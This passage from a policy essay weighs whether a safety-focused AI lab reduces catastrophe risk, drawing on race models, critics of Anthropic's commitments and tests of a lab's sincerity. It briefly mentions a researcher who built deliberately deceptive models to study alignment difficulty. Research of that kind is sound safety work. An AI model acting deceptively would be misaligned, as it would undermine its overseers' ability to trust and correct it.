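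Gan also calculates what happens if one of three labs almost stops research on more capable models. Its rivals cut the share of computing they devote to that research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57%. If a common rule forced all three labs to slow down equally, the chance would fall to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the rule's benefit. This supports Anthropic's claim that pausing alone does much less than pausing together, though pausing alone still reduces the risk substantially.

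Owners barely appear in Gan's model. An impatient investor would matter mainly by making a lab value early profits more. In the baseline, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard over the race by about 8.3%. Doubling the labs' discount rate from 3% to 6% a year would raise that threshold to only about 9%. Most of the threshold comes from competition for commercial leadership.

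Gan's method builds in much of the result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks for the view that ownership matters less than competition. He assumes that racing labs put half their computing into capability research, then sets the strength of competition to whatever level makes them do so. If pressure from investors caused part of that spending, that part would still appear in the model as an effect of competition. The 75% figure is also an input, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he starts from 25% instead, competition explains on average 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 65%.

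In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about what selfish firms will do. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance capabilities while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, only holding back is stable.

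The level of risk that counts as "high" may not reassure the public. If racing at full speed makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year and safety research advances at half that speed, holding back to match safety research would cut profit growth to 10%. In that case, the two firms would be better off holding back together only if racing carried a yearly disaster risk above roughly 10%. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so a company that also cared about everyone else would hold back at a lower risk. This is a point in favour of having a safety-focused lab in the race, as long as it continues to care about other people.

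Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information usually adds danger, but the two models differ in timing. In the 2013 model, teams choose once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other, so information helps them catch a rival that cheats. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds effects in both directions when states race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while evenly matched ones have more reason to take risks.

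Labs release AI systems every few months and can react to one another, so the later model describes them better. In that case, outside evaluators could help by revealing what labs have built but not released. Gan goes further and finds that if every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Anthropic generally kept such research private to avoid speeding up the field. Gan acknowledges that real publications are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read them too.

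Labs that fall behind may be especially dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and links the unsafe choices to falling behind. The participants risked only their own winnings, though, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a risk to everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes another reason to rush, the "Saviour's Trap", which arises when rivals differ in their chances of building safe AI, or believe they do. If Anthropic thinks its AI would be safer than OpenAI's, its concern for safety becomes a reason to build it first.

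### Whether the benefit survives

Many of Anthropic's critics accept that a careful lab could help and doubt that it will stay careful. They are arguing about q.

One critic compared the company's promises with its conduct. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as if making AI safe might prove extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise. If it did prove that hard, Anthropic's job would be to sound the alarm. In December 2024, Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had built deliberately deceptive models, said new results showed that the problem wasn't trivial. In July 2025, Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers would be unable to control the technology. The critic could find no rule for when Anthropic would conclude that making AI safe was extremely hard.

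Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026 partly answers this criticism. But he cited faster AI research and an accident at OpenAI, not a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance, so outsiders still can't predict what would make the company stop.

Other critics think q is high for any lab at the frontier. They argue that a cloud company won't spend billions on models that a lab might withhold for unselfish reasons, so a lab has to behave like a profit-maximiser or lose its computing power. They recommend ignoring labs' internal policies and treating their policy work as ordinary lobbying, but they make an exception for technical safety research because safer models also sell better.

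Events in 2026 count against the strongest version of this view. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and Amazon and Google agreed to their largest investments in the company. Investors will evidently tolerate some restraint by a fast-growing lab, though it is much less certain that they would tolerate it from a struggling one.

Conditional supporters accept the money as long as something keeps q low. Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, encouraged support for responsible scaling policies in 2023, but he also wrote that voluntary policies couldn't replace regulation and that the public should demand more safety than such policies provided. The Anthropic employee says he would resign over a serious or deliberate violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or if Anthropic abolished the trust without a good replacement.

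Mowshowitz respects the founders' control of the company and much of their record, but thinks the prospectus understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also remarks that Anthropic's stock and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. An investor choosing between them has no reason to consider that outcome, so shareholders may punish the company much more readily for losing a quarter's growth than for slightly increasing the chance of catastrophe.

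The table assigns invented numbers to these positions to show how each view changes the result from a starting point of b = 2, a = 1 and q = 50%. None of the people in the table has endorsed these numbers.

| Position | What it disputes | Invented values | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employee | b is large and q is low | b = 3, q = 20% | 1.4 points lower |
| Tallinn | a is small, because others would have paid | a = 0.2 | 0.8 points lower |
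| Critic of "moderate accelerationists" | b is small and a is large | b = 0.5, a = 2 | 1.75 points higher |
| Critic of Anthropic's promises | q is high | q = 80% | 0.6 points higher |
| Mowshowitz | q depends largely on the founders | q = 30% to 70% | 0.4 points lower to 0.4 higher |
| Gan | a depends on how many labs are racing | a = 0.2 to 2 | 0.8 points lower to 1 point higher |

Better governance would change the conclusion of the critic of Anthropic's promises. It would not change the conclusion of the critic of the "moderate accelerationists", who estimates that a lab would do harm even if it never lost its benefit.

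### Tests for judging a lab

Since nobody can measure b, a or q, commentators look for behaviour that a purely commercial lab wouldn't show.

Amodei's preferred test is whether a company makes costly refusals, such as Anthropic's in the Pentagon dispute. A refusal is better evidence when outsiders can see how much it cost and the company can't easily earn the money back. But a refusal can also be good advertising to cautious customers and to researchers who share the lab's values.

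Another test is whether a lab keeps its promises, especially when they become burdensome. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy made this test harder to apply. One commentator asked the Anthropic employee what would count as a deliberate violation if rewriting the policy once it became burdensome didn't. Anthropic changed the rule through its own procedure and announced the change, so it didn't break the rule in the ordinary sense. A company that can change its rules this way will pass almost any test of whether it follows its current ones.

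The critic who compared promises with conduct therefore asks instead whether the company points out the promises it drops. He says Anthropic earlier removed commitments without clearly announcing it, including one to define the next set of safeguards before training models that needed the current set. Open withdrawal, as in February 2026, is better, but it also spares a company the embarrassment of being caught, so a company may choose it for reasons other than safety.

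Employees can apply a stricter version by writing down in advance what would make them leave. The critic urges Anthropic's staff to do this, and the employee who replied to similar criticism had already done so. He says he won't count his pay or the donations he has pledged as reasons to stay. But outsiders learn something from a resignation only if the person who resigned can explain it. The critic reports that Anthropic's severance agreements once stopped some former staff from criticising the company, and that Anthropic backed down after a public outcry over similar agreements at OpenAI.

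The critic of the "moderate accelerationists" would look at current harms that are expensive to fix. He thinks Anthropic prefers to campaign on dangers with cheap remedies, such as filters that block questions about biological weapons. It says much less about paying the writers whose work it trained on, or about pollution from data centres. He expects a lab that plays down a costly problem today to play down a larger one later. That is a reasonable warning, but a company could treat authors badly and still be serious about preventing catastrophes, because paying authors and preventing catastrophes compete for money and attention.

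A lab's support for binding rules may be the most informative test, since a law would still apply to the lab after its leaders or investors changed. The result depends on which rules the lab supports, because a developer can endorse a law requiring companies to publish their safety plans without having to slow down.

Gan applies the same point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In his model, requiring every lab to raise safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs respond by racing harder. Adding a common speed limit lowers it to about 4%. By this standard, Amodei's support for a legal speed limit matters more than Anthropic's signature on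 the accord.

A lab can want strict rules for commercial reasons. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A limit on the pace of AI development might appeal to a leading lab if it stopped competitors from catching up, or to the second-place lab if it stopped the leader from pulling away.
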